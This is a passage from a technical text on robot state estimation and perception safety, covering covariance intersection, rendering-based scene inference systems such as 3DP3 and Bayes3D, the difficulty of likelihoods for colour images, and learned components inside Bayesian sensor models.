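2. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so the squared error is at most ωa² + (1 − ω)b². This bound contains no product of a and b, so the correlation between them doesn't matter.
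3. If P₁ and P₂ are at least as large as the true mean squared errors, the average value of this bound is at most the variance that P gives in that direction.

*On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union* (2010) explains the method as finding a joint covariance big enough for every possible correlation, then applying the ordinary Kalman update. In practice, the software divides P₁ by ω and P₂ by 1 − ω, then merges the results as if they were independent. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method gives a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. With three or more estimates, a tighter bound may exist.

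This safety means giving up any gain in precision when two sensors measure the same thing. If the laser measures the distance to a wall with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the sonar measures it with 0.2 m, the ordinary formula gives a combined standard deviation of 0.089 m. Covariance intersection uses the laser's estimate alone, so the standard deviation stays at 0.1 m. The sonar can still reveal a glass door. Forsling and colleagues note that the method works best when each estimate is precise in a direction where the other is poor, as in the corridor example.

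### Using what is known to be independent

*State Estimation* (2026) criticises covariance intersection for treating all its data as totally correlated, even if some of it is independent. Split covariance intersection addresses this by dividing each covariance into a part that may be correlated and a part that the engineer knows to be independent. The software enlarges only the first part:

P₁′ = P₁(possibly shared) / ω + P₁(independent)

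P₂′ = P₂(possibly shared) / (1 − ω) + P₂(independent)

It then merges the estimates with the ordinary formula, using P₁′ and P₂′.

Suppose the laser and the sonar each have a variance of 0.01 m², of which 0.002 m² comes from the shared bracket and 0.008 m² from each device's own noise. With ω = ½, each variance becomes 0.004 + 0.008 = 0.012 m², and the merged variance is 0.006 m², a standard deviation of 0.077 m. The ordinary formula would give 0.071 m and plain covariance intersection 0.1 m. If the bracket error is identical for both sensors, 0.077 m is the true standard deviation of the merged estimate.

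The method requires the engineer to justify the split. An uncertainty budget like the corridor laser's could provide that justification, because it lists each source of error separately. If the engineer wrongly classifies a shared error as independent, the merged estimate can again be overconfident.

### Overconfident inputs and shared offsets

*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states that the guarantee requires each input covariance to be at least as large as the actual one. Suppose the sonar has the same 0.3 m offset as the parked robot's laser, and after 100 readings each reports a standard deviation of 0.01 m. Covariance intersection then produces an estimate with the same offset and also reports 0.01 m. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the inputs didn't meet its condition. Each had a true mean squared error of at least 0.3² = 0.09 m² but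 reported 0.0001 m². An engineer who suspects such an offset must include it in the variances before merging the estimates.

Covariance intersection also does not help when two sensors respond to different objects. At a glass door, the laser might measure the nearest obstacle at 9 m and the sonar at 1.8 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. With equal weights, the merged estimate is 5.4 m, where there is no obstacle, and the reported standard deviation is still 0.1 m. A related method, covariance union, gives a standard deviation large enough to cover both measurements, about 3.6 m in this case.

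For braking, the robot should stop if any sensor detects something close, rather than merge the distances, although false alarms from all the sensors then add up. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree would reduce the false alarms. But if the third sensor were a camera that also saw through the glass, the laser and the camera would outvote the sonar, and the robot would drive into the door.

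## Inferring a scene by rendering guesses and comparing them with the data

At the glass door, the laser measured 9 m and the sonar 1.8 m. No single distance accounts for both readings, but a scene with a pane of glass 1.8 m away and a wall 9 m away does, because light passes through the glass and sound bounces off it. If the state is a whole scene, the sensor model has to predict readings from that scene. Software does this by rendering, which means computing the image a sensor would record from a given arrangement of objects.

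Researchers call this approach analysis by synthesis, or inverse graphics:

1. Propose a scene, meaning a list of objects with a position and orientation for each.
2. Render what the sensor would record if that scene were real.
3. Score the match between the rendered data and the actual data with a likelihood.
4. Keep, change or discard the proposal according to its score and its prior probability, then repeat.

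The beam model compares a predicted reading with a measured one for a single beam and a known map. In scene inference, the objects are unknown too, and a depth camera, which measures a distance at every pixel, supplies thousands of readings at once.

In *Vision-as-Inverse-Graphics Agent via Interleaved Multimodal Reasoning*, Yin, Ge and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Larry Roberts's 1963 thesis on the "blocks world" of simple solids. From the 1990s, vision researchers similarly described human sight as Bayesian inference about the scene that caused an image. In 2015, a language called Picture let programmers write such models as probabilistic programs, which make random choices, and then infer which choices could have produced a given image. It had some success with faces, bodies and objects, but early systems of this kind relied on slow, general-purpose searches.

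### Shapes and contacts in 3DP3

*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to real scenes, estimating the pose (position and orientation) of several household objects on a table from a depth image.

3DP3 first learns the shape of each object from a few depth images, five in the main experiments. It divides a box around the object into small cubes called voxels and gives each a 50% probability of being filled. It then traces the camera's rays to find which voxels are empty, because a ray passed through them, and which are filled, because a ray stopped there. Voxels that no ray reached, mostly inside the object, stay uncertain. The result is an occupancy grid for a single object.

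A scene graph then records whether each object has its own independent pose or rests on another object. For a resting object, the prior specifies which faces touch, how far the object is from the centre of the surface, how it is turned, and a gap of around 1 cm or less. If a can stands on a box, the many pixels on the box therefore help determine the can's tilt. The software also has to infer these contacts. Five objects allow 1,296 graphs, and the prior gives equal probability to all of them.

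### The likelihood of a depth image

To score a scene, 3DP3 renders its depth image and converts both that image and the real one into points in space. The likelihood of the real points is

p(z | x) = Πᵢ [ C / B + (1 − C) × nᵢ / (K × V) ]

Here x is the scene and z is the set of observed points. The product runs over every observed point i. K is the number of rendered points, and nᵢ is the number of those points within distance r of observed point i. V is the volume of a ball of radius r, and B is the volume of the whole scene.

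In this formula, an observed point is drawn from a small ball around a randomly chosen rendered point with probability 1 − C. With probability C, it is an outlier, which could be anywhere in the scene. The outlier term plays the same role as the beam model's random readings. Gaussian noise would be more natural than balls, but using balls made the computation about ten times faster.

Suppose the scene occupies 1 m³, the image has 10,000 points, r is 5 mm and C is 0.1. An observed point with five rendered points within r of it has a density of about 860 per cubic metre, while a point with none has a density of 0.1. Each extra point that a scene accounts for therefore multiplies its odds by about 8,600, and ten extra points multiply them by about 10³⁹.

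Those odds are far too extreme, because the product treats the points as independent. If the camera's distances to a box are all 6 mm too long, every point on the front of the box falls outside the balls for the correct pose. The posterior then puts nearly all its probability on a pose 6 mm too far back, as happened with the laser with the 0.3 m offset. The formula also lets an observed point match any rendered point, whichever pixel it came from. Unlike the endpoint model's score, the formula is a probability density, so a verifier could use it. It is weaker for that purpose because Gothoskar and colleagues treat C and r as settings, not as measured properties of the camera.

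### Searching for the scene, and the results

The search starts from a rough pose for each object, which a neural network can supply. It then repeatedly proposes a change to the scene and uses the Metropolis-Hastings rule to accept or reject it. If a change and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the rule always accepts a change that raises the posterior probability, and it accepts one that lowers it with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the old one. Some changes move an object, while others change which support an object is attached to without moving anything. In the long run, the search visits each scene in proportion to its posterior probability.

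Gothoskar and colleagues compared 3DP3 with DenseFusion, a neural network, on 2,949 real images from YCB-Video, a standard robotics dataset. The table shows how often the average surface error was below 0.5 cm for six of the 21 objects. The middle column gives the results for a version of 3DP3 that ignored contacts.

| Object | 3DP3 | Without contacts | DenseFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 93% | 87% | 50% |
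| Scissors | 75% | 69% | 20% |
| Large clamp | 68% | 64% | 25% |
| Cracker box | 90% | 83% | 79% |
| Mug | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| Tuna can | 81% | 80% | 91% |

3DP3 did better than DenseFusion on 17 of the 21 objects and worse on three. At a tolerance of 2 cm, the two performed almost equally. In this test, 3DP3 took its starting poses from DenseFusion, so the results show how much rendering can correct a network's pose estimates, not how well rendering works alone.

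In a second test, on 2,000 synthetic images, 3DP3 ran without help from DenseFusion. When part of a cracker box was outside the image, 3DP3 placed the box within 1 cm in 60% of images, compared with 1% for DenseFusion. When another object partly hid a sugar box, DenseFusion did better, at 40% compared with 30% for 3DP3.

3DP3 was about 20 times slower than DenseFusion. The researchers gave 3DP3 the number and types of objects in each image. Its model allows solid objects to overlap.

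Networks have improved greatly since then. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of competitions whose core datasets include YCB-Video. The main score is the share of objects placed correctly, averaged over several tolerances. For objects seen in training, the best score rose from 56.9% to 85.6% by 2023. For objects not seen in training, the best method in 2024 scored 82.1%, taking 25 seconds per image, and another scored 75.9% in 0.8 seconds. 3DP3's lead over DenseFusion is therefore no evidence that rendering is more accurate than today's networks. Rendering is useful in a safety argument because it provides an explicit p(z | x).

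### Bayes3D

Two years later, *Bayes3D* (Gothoskar, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023) made this kind of inference fast enough for a moving robot. It keeps the outlier term but replaces the balls with Gaussian noise, and it infers the outlier rate and the size of the noise for each image instead of fixing them in advance. When the researchers fixed the noise at a low value, the system confused objects more often in very noisy images of 19 objects.

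Rendering every possible scene would take too long. Suppose an object can be anywhere on a table 1 m square, facing any direction. A grid with steps of 1 cm and 5° has 720,000 poses. Bayes3D scores the poses on a coarse grid, picks a cell at random with probability proportional to its score, and divides that cell more finely. With coarse steps of 10 cm and 30°, it renders 1,200 poses, then 600 more within the chosen cell. A graphics processor can render 2,048 of Bayes3D's guesses in parallel.

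When a scene contains several objects, the system uses sequential Monte Carlo to add them one at a time. The first object accounts for some of the points and the outlier term accounts for the rest, so the inferred outlier rate starts high and falls with each new object. Like a particle filter, the system keeps many weighted guesses, each describing the whole scene.

In a tracking test, the researchers simulated a camera moving around one object on a table and gave the system the camera's starting pose. The results table shows the speed and error for two of the three objects.

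| Object | Image size in pixels | Frames per second | Position error | Angle error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard bottle | 25 × 25 | 103 | 0.13 cm | 1.5° |
| Mustard bottle | 200 × 200 | 15 | 0.002 cm | 0.7° |
| Drill | 25 × 25 | 104 | 0.49 cm | 2.9° |
| Drill | 200 × 200 | 14 | 0.27 cm | 1.3° |

The simulated images came from the same kind of renderer that Bayes3D uses, so a real camera would probably produce larger errors. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot arm, but reported only examples from those runs.

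Bayes3D's posterior matters most when the image is ambiguous. If a mug's handle is out of sight, the system spreads probability over the angles that would hide it. If a cereal box hides most of an object that could be a hammer or a dumbbell, the system divides the probability between them. The researchers compared these probabilities with those of neural networks they had trained, using a score that penalises confident mistakes. The networks needed much more training data to score as well, and did worse on scenes unlike their training data. These were small networks on narrow tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger ones.

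The model assumes that every object stands on the table and none rests on another. The user also has to supply the number of objects and a library of their shapes.

### A posterior or a single best scene

Arriaga, Adam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian Inverse Physics for Neuro-Symbolic Robot Learning* that many different scenes can produce the same image, and that computing all of them can take a lot of computation time. A common shortcut is to return only the most probable scene, but this discards the other possible scenes and their probabilities, which a safety argument needs. Suppose a mug's handle is equally likely to be anywhere in a hidden arc of 90°, and a robot's gripper would hit it in 30° of that arc. The probability of a collision is one in three. If the system returned only one best angle, and that angle was outside those 30°, the robot's planner would have no sign of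 the danger.

Some recent systems do report a posterior. In *GenMatter*, Li, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) use Bayesian inference to group moving points into small blobs of matter, and the blobs into objects. They showed 150 people displays of moving dots and asked whether two marked dots belonged to the same object. Across 27 displays, the system's accuracy closely followed people's, with an r² of 0.86. But on one slow-moving display, 84% of people and 88% of the system's runs gave the wrong answer. Agreement with people is therefore not evidence that the system's probabilities are correct.

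GenMatter also scores depth and motion estimates from other software, not the camera's pixels. It keeps only one sample of the posterior at a time, so showing its uncertainty takes repeated runs or many successive samples. It processes 0.8 frames per second using every data point, and nearly 10 using one point in 128, with no significant loss of tracking accuracy.

*Rendering-Aware Bayesian 3D Gaussian Splatting with Native Uncertainty and Adaptive Complexity Control* (2026) puts a posterior over scenes built from thousands of small Gaussian blobs. The variance of a blob's position shrinks as more image data supports it, so parts that the images barely cover stay uncertain. The software still fits the scene with an ordinary measure of image difference and uses the Bayesian part only to track uncertainty.

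A neural network can also produce a range of answers without rendering anything. *SE(3)-PoseFlow* (2025) describes a network that generates many possible poses for a mug with a hidden handle, and a robot that takes all of them into account when planning its grasp. Such a network is an inverse sensor model, so its probabilities depend on the poses in its training data.

Other systems return a single scene. *G6D* (2026) refines several guesses at an object's pose and keeps the one whose outline and depth best match the image. *Infer3D* (Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs an object from one photograph, starting from 600 guesses and returning the best after about 2.8 minutes. On photographs of fire hydrants from unfamiliar angles, its views of the object had roughly half the squared error of those from a network that computes the shape in one pass. The network was slightly better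 on familiar angles. Infer3D also received the true depth in this test, but it did better than the network even without depth.

A language-model agent can infer a scene by writing code for a 3D graphics program, rendering the result, comparing it with a photograph and editing the code. The agent of Yin and colleagues repeats this loop until it judges the match good enough. In one of their tests, the agent adjusted a virtual camera to match a target picture. Keeping the best of four candidate edits at each step, instead of making only one, reduced the pixel error from 8.56 to 5.47, so a search that tries one edit at a time can stop well short of the best available answer.

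He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Blender*, split the work into stages for shape, material, layout and lighting. They found that mistakes in early stages can carry through to the end. The same model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the code and checked the result, so it may overlook its own errors.

One of He and colleagues' photographs shows a basket whose contents are mostly hidden. The agent filled it with round loaves, but the real basket held bread sticks. They note that the loaves fit the visible outline equally well. A stronger model could not have told which kind of bread it was from that picture, but a posterior would have included both.

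### What people can check

When a system renders its guesses, people can compare the renderings with the data even if nobody knows the true scene, whereas they can check a classifier's label only if they know the correct one.

The rendered image predicts every pixel. Subtracting it from the real image gives a residual image, which shows where the two disagree. Suppose the model expects 5% outliers in an image of 10,000 points. About 500 scattered outliers would be normal, but 500 in one patch probably mean that the guessed scene is missing something. The total is the same in both cases, so an engineer has to look at how the outliers are arranged, as in the whiteness test for a filter.

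A laboratory can also measure the outlier rate. If the camera produces 2% outliers when viewing a known scene and Bayes3D infers 15% on a robot, something other than the camera is probably causing the difference. Finally, anyone can read the list of objects and see that it contains no glass doors.

A wrong scene can still leave a small residual. Kiruga and colleagues took a one-pass network's 3D reconstruction, rendered it from the original viewpoint, and used the error to detect unfamiliar images. Detection scored only 0.55 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because such networks tend to copy the photograph onto whatever shape they produce. Infer3D's own first attempt at reproducing the photograph was a much better warning sign, scoring 0.96 to 0.997. A robot can also test the scene as a filter tests its estimate, by predicting the image from its next position, because a wrong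 shape that matches from one side will often fail to match from another.

### Missing objects and missed explanations

None of these systems can infer an object that its model does not allow. If a wrench lay behind the cereal box, Bayes3D's probabilities for the hammer and the dumbbell would still add up to 100%. The model treats the points from an object that resembles nothing in the library as outliers. If a person stood in the corridor and covered 800 of the 10,000 points, the model could raise its outlier rate to 8% and assign a very high probability to an empty corridor. The robot should therefore treat any cluster of outliers as an obstacle. An engineer could also add an "unknown object" of adjustable size to the library, but its prior probability would have to come from a survey of real corridors.

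Showing that the search has found the right explanation is also hard. Recomputing the score of the scene it returned is easy, but that does not rule out a better scene elsewhere. If two scenes fit equally well and the search finds only one, the system gives that scene a probability near 100% instead of 50%. Bayes3D could miss a thin object if no position on its coarse grid lines up with the object well enough to score highly.

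A verifier could avoid the problem for one object on the 1 m table by scoring all 720,000 poses in 352 batches of 2,048. It would also need a limit on how much the score can change between neighbouring poses. Two objects have about 520 billion pose combinations, which would take 250 million batches.

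## Why colour camera images resist an explicit sensor model

A depth image depends mainly on the shapes and positions of objects, but a colour image also depends on paint, lamps, shadows and the weather. A sensor model for a colour camera therefore has to predict all of these before it can assign a probability to an image.

### The light that reaches a pixel

The camera itself is the easy part to model. In the EMVA 1288 example, a pixel with a signal of 1,000 units had noise with a standard deviation of about 10 units, or 1%. If the exact amount of light reaching each pixel were known, the likelihood of an image would be a product of bell curves, one per pixel.

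Predicting the light is much harder. The brightness of a matte surface is roughly the light that falls on it multiplied by the share its paint reflects. A white wall that reflects 80% of 250 units of light looks as bright as a grey wall that reflects 40% of 500 units. The light that falls on the wall depends on every lamp, on reflections from other surfaces, and on things outside the picture, such as a window behind the camera.

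Engineers call such quantities nuisance variables, because they affect the reading but nobody wants to know them for their own sake. If n stands for all of them, the sensor model is an average over every value they could take:

p(z | x) = ∫ p(z | x, n) p(n | x) dn

Here z is the image and x is the state, such as the positions of the walls and people. The first factor compares the image with a rendering of that state under particular lamps and materials. The second is the prior probability of those lamps and materials.

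Nobody can compute this integral for an ordinary scene. *Differentiable Inverse Graphics for Zero-shot Scene Reconstruction and Robot Grasping* (2026) uses a simple description, with one lamp that has a position and an intensity, and objects that each have one colour and four other material properties. Five objects and the lamp need about 39 numbers. Trying ten values for each number would take 10³⁹ renderings, so the system searches for one good set of values. A real corridor has several lamps and patterned surfaces, so it would need more numbers.

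Averaging over random guesses doesn't work either. If a guess at the lamps makes each of a million pixels wrong by 1%, about as much as the noise, its likelihood is e^−500,000 times that of a perfect guess, so almost every random guess contributes almost nothing to the average. *The Wreath Process* (2015), a paper on inferring geometric shapes from images, describes the same problem and compares the image with blurred, noisy renderings instead of exact ones.

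Keeping only the best guess can also hide which explanation is more probable. Suppose a flat painted wall would produce the image for lamp positions across a range of 20°, but a dented wall would do so only across 0.2°. Each wall fits the image perfectly at its best lamp position. But if all lamp positions are equally likely, integrating over them makes the image 100 times more likely with the flat wall, because the dented wall requires the lamp to be in a much narrower range.

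Engineers also have no agreed prior to put into the integral. Suppose a dark patch on the floor could be a shadow or the top of a stairwell, and the two would look identical from where the robot stands. If an engineer assumes that shadows are 1,000 times as common as stairwells, the robot gives the stairwell a probability of about 0.1%, but if the engineer assumes 50 times, the probability is about 2%. More images from the same position won't change either probability.

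Most software simplifies the light. *RoomLight* (2026), which develops a learned prior for indoor lighting, reports that virtually all methods that estimate lighting assume it comes from far away and so falls equally on every part of the scene. But in a corridor with a small bare lamp 2.5 m above the floor, the floor 2.5 m to one side gets only about 35% as much light as the floor directly below.

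### A missing pedestrian against a shading error

Small errors in the predicted light can make a sensor model favour the wrong scene. Suppose a camera takes an image of a million pixels, and the software treats their errors as independent and Gaussian. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of a scene is then minus the following cost:

cost = ½ × the sum over pixels of (error / noise)²

A pedestrian in the corridor blocks some light and reflects some, so a renderer that includes the pedestrian has to recompute the light everywhere. If its approximations leave every pixel wrong by a tenth of the noise level, the cost is

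½ × 1,000,000 × 0.1² = 5,000

Now suppose the software leaves out the pedestrian, who covers 400 pixels, and predicts the rest of the image correctly. Those 400 pixels are wrong by three times the noise level, and the cost is

½ × 400 × 3² = 1,800

The scene without the pedestrian has a log-likelihood 3,200 units higher, which is odds of about 10¹³⁹⁰ to 1. The correct scene, with the pedestrian, would have the higher likelihood only if the pedestrian covered more than 1,100 pixels. At the brightness in the EMVA example, the shading error is one unit in 1,000, far too small for a person to see.

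This result comes from the mismatch between the rendering and the world, not from sensor noise. Random noise would change the gap of 3,200 by only about 120 in a typical image. If the renderer got the light exactly right, the same noisy camera would favour the scene with the pedestrian by 1,800 units. As the table shows, neither better data nor a more cautious noise setting helps.

| Change | Cost of the shading error | Cost of leaving out the pedestrian |
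|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 1,800 |
| Camera with half the noise | 20,000 | 7,200 |
| Ten images of the same scene | 50,000 | 18,000 |
| Software assumes ten times the real noise | 50 | 18 |

The last row is a form of tempering. *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs* (2013) describes software that infers how loosely a rendering should match the image. This avoids implausibly extreme odds but leaves the ratio between these two penalties unchanged.

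The right correction is to model the error that the pixels share. If the software adds one unknown for the overall brightness, with a prior about as wide as the pixel noise, and averages over it, a uniform error lowers the log-likelihood by about 7 units instead of 5,000. Real shading errors vary from place to place, so the software would need many brightness unknowns. But if it could adjust the light on every small patch, it could also attribute the pedestrian's pixels to unusual lighting.

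In *Bayesian object localisation in images*, Sullivan, Blake and colleagues (2001) described camera noise as negligible compared with changes in lighting and differences between objects of the same kind. They warned that when an object moves slightly, treating neighbouring pixels as independent can exaggerate the change in likelihood by several hundred orders of magnitude. They also argued that the likelihood must cover the whole image, including the background, because an image contains evidence about where an object is not.

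Modern scene models have errors much larger than the one in the example. *Rendering-Aware Bayesian 3D Gaussian Splatting with Native Uncertainty and Adaptive Complexity Control* represented scenes as small Gaussian blobs and predicted images from new viewpoints with a typical error of about 4% of the full brightness range. In a million-pixel image with 1% noise, an error of that size would lower the log-likelihood by about 8 million. The paper set the model's pixel noise from these errors, so the noise reflects how badly the scene fits rather than how the camera behaves. The resulting 95% intervals contained about 99.6% of the pixels in new images. Even with that coverage, the intervals could miss every pixel of a pedestrian who fills 400 pixels, because those are only 0.04% of a million-pixel image.

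Neural networks that learn a world model by reconstructing camera images have a similar weakness. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) explains that training usually gives every pixel equal weight, so neglecting a small but important part of the scene adds almost nothing to the training error.

Giving important pixels more weight would help if we knew in advance which ones mattered. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) covers up parts of an image, measures how much the controller's output changes, and weights the pixels accordingly. This is sensible for predicting what that controller will do, but if the controller ignores pedestrians, their pixels get a low weight.

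### Depth instead of colour

The simplest solution is to ignore colour. *GSplatLoc* (2024) finds a camera's position by matching only depth against a map made of Gaussian blobs, which makes it less sensitive to lighting. The depth likelihoods in 3DP3 and Bayes3D have the same advantage.

A system that uses only depth can't tell a red traffic light from a green one, read a sign, or see painted lane markings. It could stop the corridor robot from hitting a wall, but a car would need another sensor to detect these, and a model of that sensor.

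### Features instead of pixels

Software can also process both images first and compare the results. Sullivan and colleagues passed each image through a grid of filters and learned from training images how each filter responds to an object and to the background. At the spacing they needed, filters that averaged a patch gave correlated outputs, but filters that subtracted the surroundings from the centre did not. Multiplying the likelihoods is much more reasonable for the second kind of filter, although uncorrelated outputs can still be dependent.

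Today the features usually come from a large neural network. Infer3D, which reconstructs an object from one photograph, normally scores its guesses by combining pixel errors with a learned measure of visual similarity. When Kiruga and colleagues moved from synthetic cars to photographs of real ones, comparing pixels failed because the training images lacked the reflections, lighting and materials of the real photographs. They replaced the pixel comparison with features from the DINOv2 network, along with depth.

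A similarity score between features, however, is only heuristic, like the endpoint model's score, so a verifier can't use it as p(z | x). An engineer also can't calculate which changes in a scene leave the features unchanged. *Rethinking Pose Refinement in 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) likewise avoids pixel errors when finding a camera's position, describing them as highly sensitive to changes in appearance. It multiplies two other measures of fit, which are heuristic weights too.

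Features can discard the pedestrian along with the nuisance variables. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) trained a world model to predict features of future images instead of their pixels. In small-scale experiments, it matched standard methods in plain scenes and did much better when the background contained distractions. But *StarWM* (2026) notes that methods without reconstruction can lose important information, and instead reconstructs only the regions selected by a learned attention map. The map has 8 × 8 cells, which can be too coarse for tiny objects. In a square image of a million pixels, the 400-pixel pedestrian would fill less than 3% of one cell.

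### Predicting what the perception software should report

In the proposal by Jha and colleagues, which they call model-centred assurance, the comparison takes place at the level of detected objects. The world model holds a list of nearby objects, with the position, size, velocity, type and likely intention of each. It predicts what the perception software should report next:

1. The software uses the prediction to decide where to look, for example for worn lane markings, and returns the difference between its findings and the prediction.
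2. If the difference is small, the system adjusts the world model slightly, as a Kalman filter would.
3. If the difference is large, a slower process with more general knowledge decides whether to distrust the sensor, change the world model, or act on the world, for instance by moving into the shade of a truck when the sun dazzles the cameras.

In a 2022 presentation, Jha and colleagues rejected pixels as too low a level for the predictions, partly because they considered colour irrelevant. Colour is relevant to traffic lights, but an object list can include their state. If the measurement is an object list instead of pixels, the likelihood becomes p(report | x), the probability that the camera and its software together produce a given report when the state is x. Lamps and paint then affect the likelihood only when they change the report.

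The predictions can also reveal objects that the detector misses. If a truck has overturned across the road and the detector doesn't recognise it, the cars behind it will still vanish from the detector's reports. The world model predicted those cars, so their disappearance produces a large prediction error. In another example, a camera on a motorway reports a bicycle where the model predicted a van, because somebody has painted a bicycle on the van's back doors. The slower process takes into account that bicycles aren't allowed on the motorway and keeps the van.

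Jha and colleagues require only that any action that is safe in the world model is also safe in the world, so the model doesn't have to be exact. The system may therefore add a "ghost" car to the model in the space that a truck hides from view, which makes it drive more cautiously.

The main weakness is a systematic fault in the perception software. If the software never detects red cars, the world model will contain none and predict none, so its predictions will match the software's reports even when the car is about to hit a red one. Like the parked robot's 0.3 m offset, this error does not show up in the difference between prediction and reading.

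Jha and colleagues would look for such faults by running the software in a simulated world for a few million miles and comparing the model it builds with the simulated truth. Systematic faults should be easy to find this way. If one car in 20 is red, for example, 10,000 simulated cars include about 500 red ones. But the simulator has to render the images, which again requires modelling light and materials, and a detector that handles simulated red paint may still miss real red paint at sunset. The argument also assumes that different kinds of sensor fail independently, which was not true of the camera and lidar detectors tested on nuScenes.

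*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites this kind of prediction as a possible way to argue that perception is accurate enough without holding each sensor to an unachievable standard. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) still described assured perception as a longer-term challenge and recommended several layers of simpler safeguards for the near term.

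*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) tested a related idea in driving simulations, using a learned world model's surprise to reject unreliable sensor input. The system kept driving well under many kinds of image corruption. But a pedestrian stepping into the road is also surprising, so rejecting surprising input risks discarding valid measurements, as gating does in a filter.

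### Calibrating the scene in advance

If the camera never moves, the engineer can photograph the empty scene instead of predicting how it will look. Isard and MacCormick tracked people this way in *BraMBLe* (2001), using one calibrated camera. From a few hundred images of each empty scene, they learned the normal range of filter outputs at each of about 3,000 points. They also learned a single model of how people look from images with people in them. For any guess about who was standing where, the software worked out which points the people would cover, used the matching model at each point, and multiplied the likelihoods.

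Every guess had to account for the same full image, so the likelihoods of scenes with no people, one person or three were directly comparable. In a 53-second recording with up to three people, the system always reported the right number when two of them crossed in front of the third, though it swapped the labels of the two in front.

The system detected reflections in a glass wall as people, and the researchers couldn't easily suppress them. Each test used background images from the same session, and the researchers expected recordings of many hours to need a background model that updates itself. Such a model might gradually absorb a person who stood still into the background. The method suits a fixed camera above a factory door better than one on a moving robot, where the background keeps changing.

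### Learned priors over scenes

A system that moves through unfamiliar places can instead learn from many images which scenes are plausible. Infer3D broadly follows Bayes' rule, combining a likelihood with priors over scenes and camera settings. Its scene prior comes from an image generator and a network that turns each generated image into a 3D object. The search considers only objects that these two networks can produce, which excludes most absurd combinations of shape and colour.

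The table compares Infer3D with one-pass networks. The scores are in decibels, and a score 10 dB lower means ten times the squared error.

| Test | Infer3D, familiar images | Infer3D, unfamiliar images | One-pass network, familiar images | One-pass network, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vases, camera at unusual angles and positions | 19.7 | 17.7 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| 11 kinds of synthetic object, randomly turned | 21.6 | 20.7 | 24.3 | 18.1 |
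| The same objects, turned and shifted | 21.6 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 14.3 |
| Rooms, through a simulated fisheye lens | 24.0 | 23.3 | 25.4 | 16.3 |

As with the fire hydrants, Infer3D did worse than the one-pass network on familiar images and better on unfamiliar ones. Its performance dropped least with the fisheye lens, where the one-pass network reconstructed the distortion as curved walls. Kiruga and colleagues had included the lens in the renderer as an unknown to infer, so this test shows the benefit of an explicit camera model, though the scenes were still of a kind the prior had learned.

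The real cars were a harder test because their appearance was outside the prior's training data. Using features and depth instead of pixels, Infer3D had an average surface error of 0.131, compared with 0.219 for a one-pass network. Giving that network the same kind of features and estimated depth reduced its error to 0.152, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not require inverting a renderer.

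Neither test included a kind of object the generator had never learned. Infer3D can't return such an object, just as Bayes3D can't return one missing from its library. A large initial error might reveal the problem, but the researchers set the alarm threshold using five familiar and five unfamiliar examples, and an engineer can't collect examples of objects nobody has thought of.

Gaussian-splat models of moving scenes depend on their priors because infinitely many arrangements of blobs can produce the same images, as Yılmaz, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Graphical X Splatting (GraphiXS)*. They add priors that favour well-behaved arrangements and keep only the most probable one, since computing the probability of every arrangement would be prohibitively slow with millions of blobs. Their likelihood is e raised to minus an image error, with added penalties on the size and opacity of the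 blobs, so it doesn't describe a camera's noise.

The method can reconstruct a scene with half the cameras missing by placing blobs where several cameras' views overlap and using them to fill in the missing views. This is useful for making a video, but a robot's planner needs to know which parts of the scene no camera saw.

Errors in other learned components can also pass into the result. *PIXLRelight* (2026) describes a system that changes the lighting in a photograph, using networks to separate surface colour from light and to estimate depth. The colour separation sometimes treats a shadow as part of the surface's colour. In one scene, the depth network flattened a bicycle into the floor, so the system rendered the new lighting as if no bicycle stood there.

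## Using learned components inside a sensor model

A neural network can do several jobs in a system that estimates its state by Bayes' rule. The table orders these jobs by how much a safety argument has to assume about the network.

| Job of the network | What a laboratory can still measure | Harm a bad network can do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose candidate states | the whole sensor model | miss the true state |
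| Estimate a few physical parameters | the plausible range of each parameter | a wrong noise level, within that range |
| Correct a physical prediction | the physical model | an error up to the correction's limit, if it has one |
| Replace the likelihood | only the overall fit | make almost any state look likely |
| Replace the filter's update | only the final error | a wrong state with no usable uncertainty |

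### Proposing states for an explicit likelihood

Suppose a network takes a laser reading and proposes possible distances to the wall. The software draws many proposals from the network's distribution, q(x | z), and gives each one a weight:

w = p(z | x) p(x) / q(x | z)

The numerator is the posterior from Bayes' rule without its scaling constant. Dividing by q corrects for how often the network proposes each state, so a distance proposed twice as often as it should be gets half the weight. This method is called importance sampling. As the number of proposals grows, the weighted set approaches the exact posterior for any network that gives some probability to every state the posterior allows.

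A bad network therefore increases the computing time needed for an accurate answer. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each proposal, estimates how many exact draws the weighted proposals are equivalent to. After its first reading, the corridor robot's correct posterior was centred on 9.21 m with a standard deviation of 0.0995 m. If the network proposes distances around 9.3 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, 10,000 proposals are equivalent to about 5,900 exact draws. If it proposes distances around 9.6 m with the same standard deviation, they are equivalent to about 750. The weighted average is close to 9.21 m in both cases.

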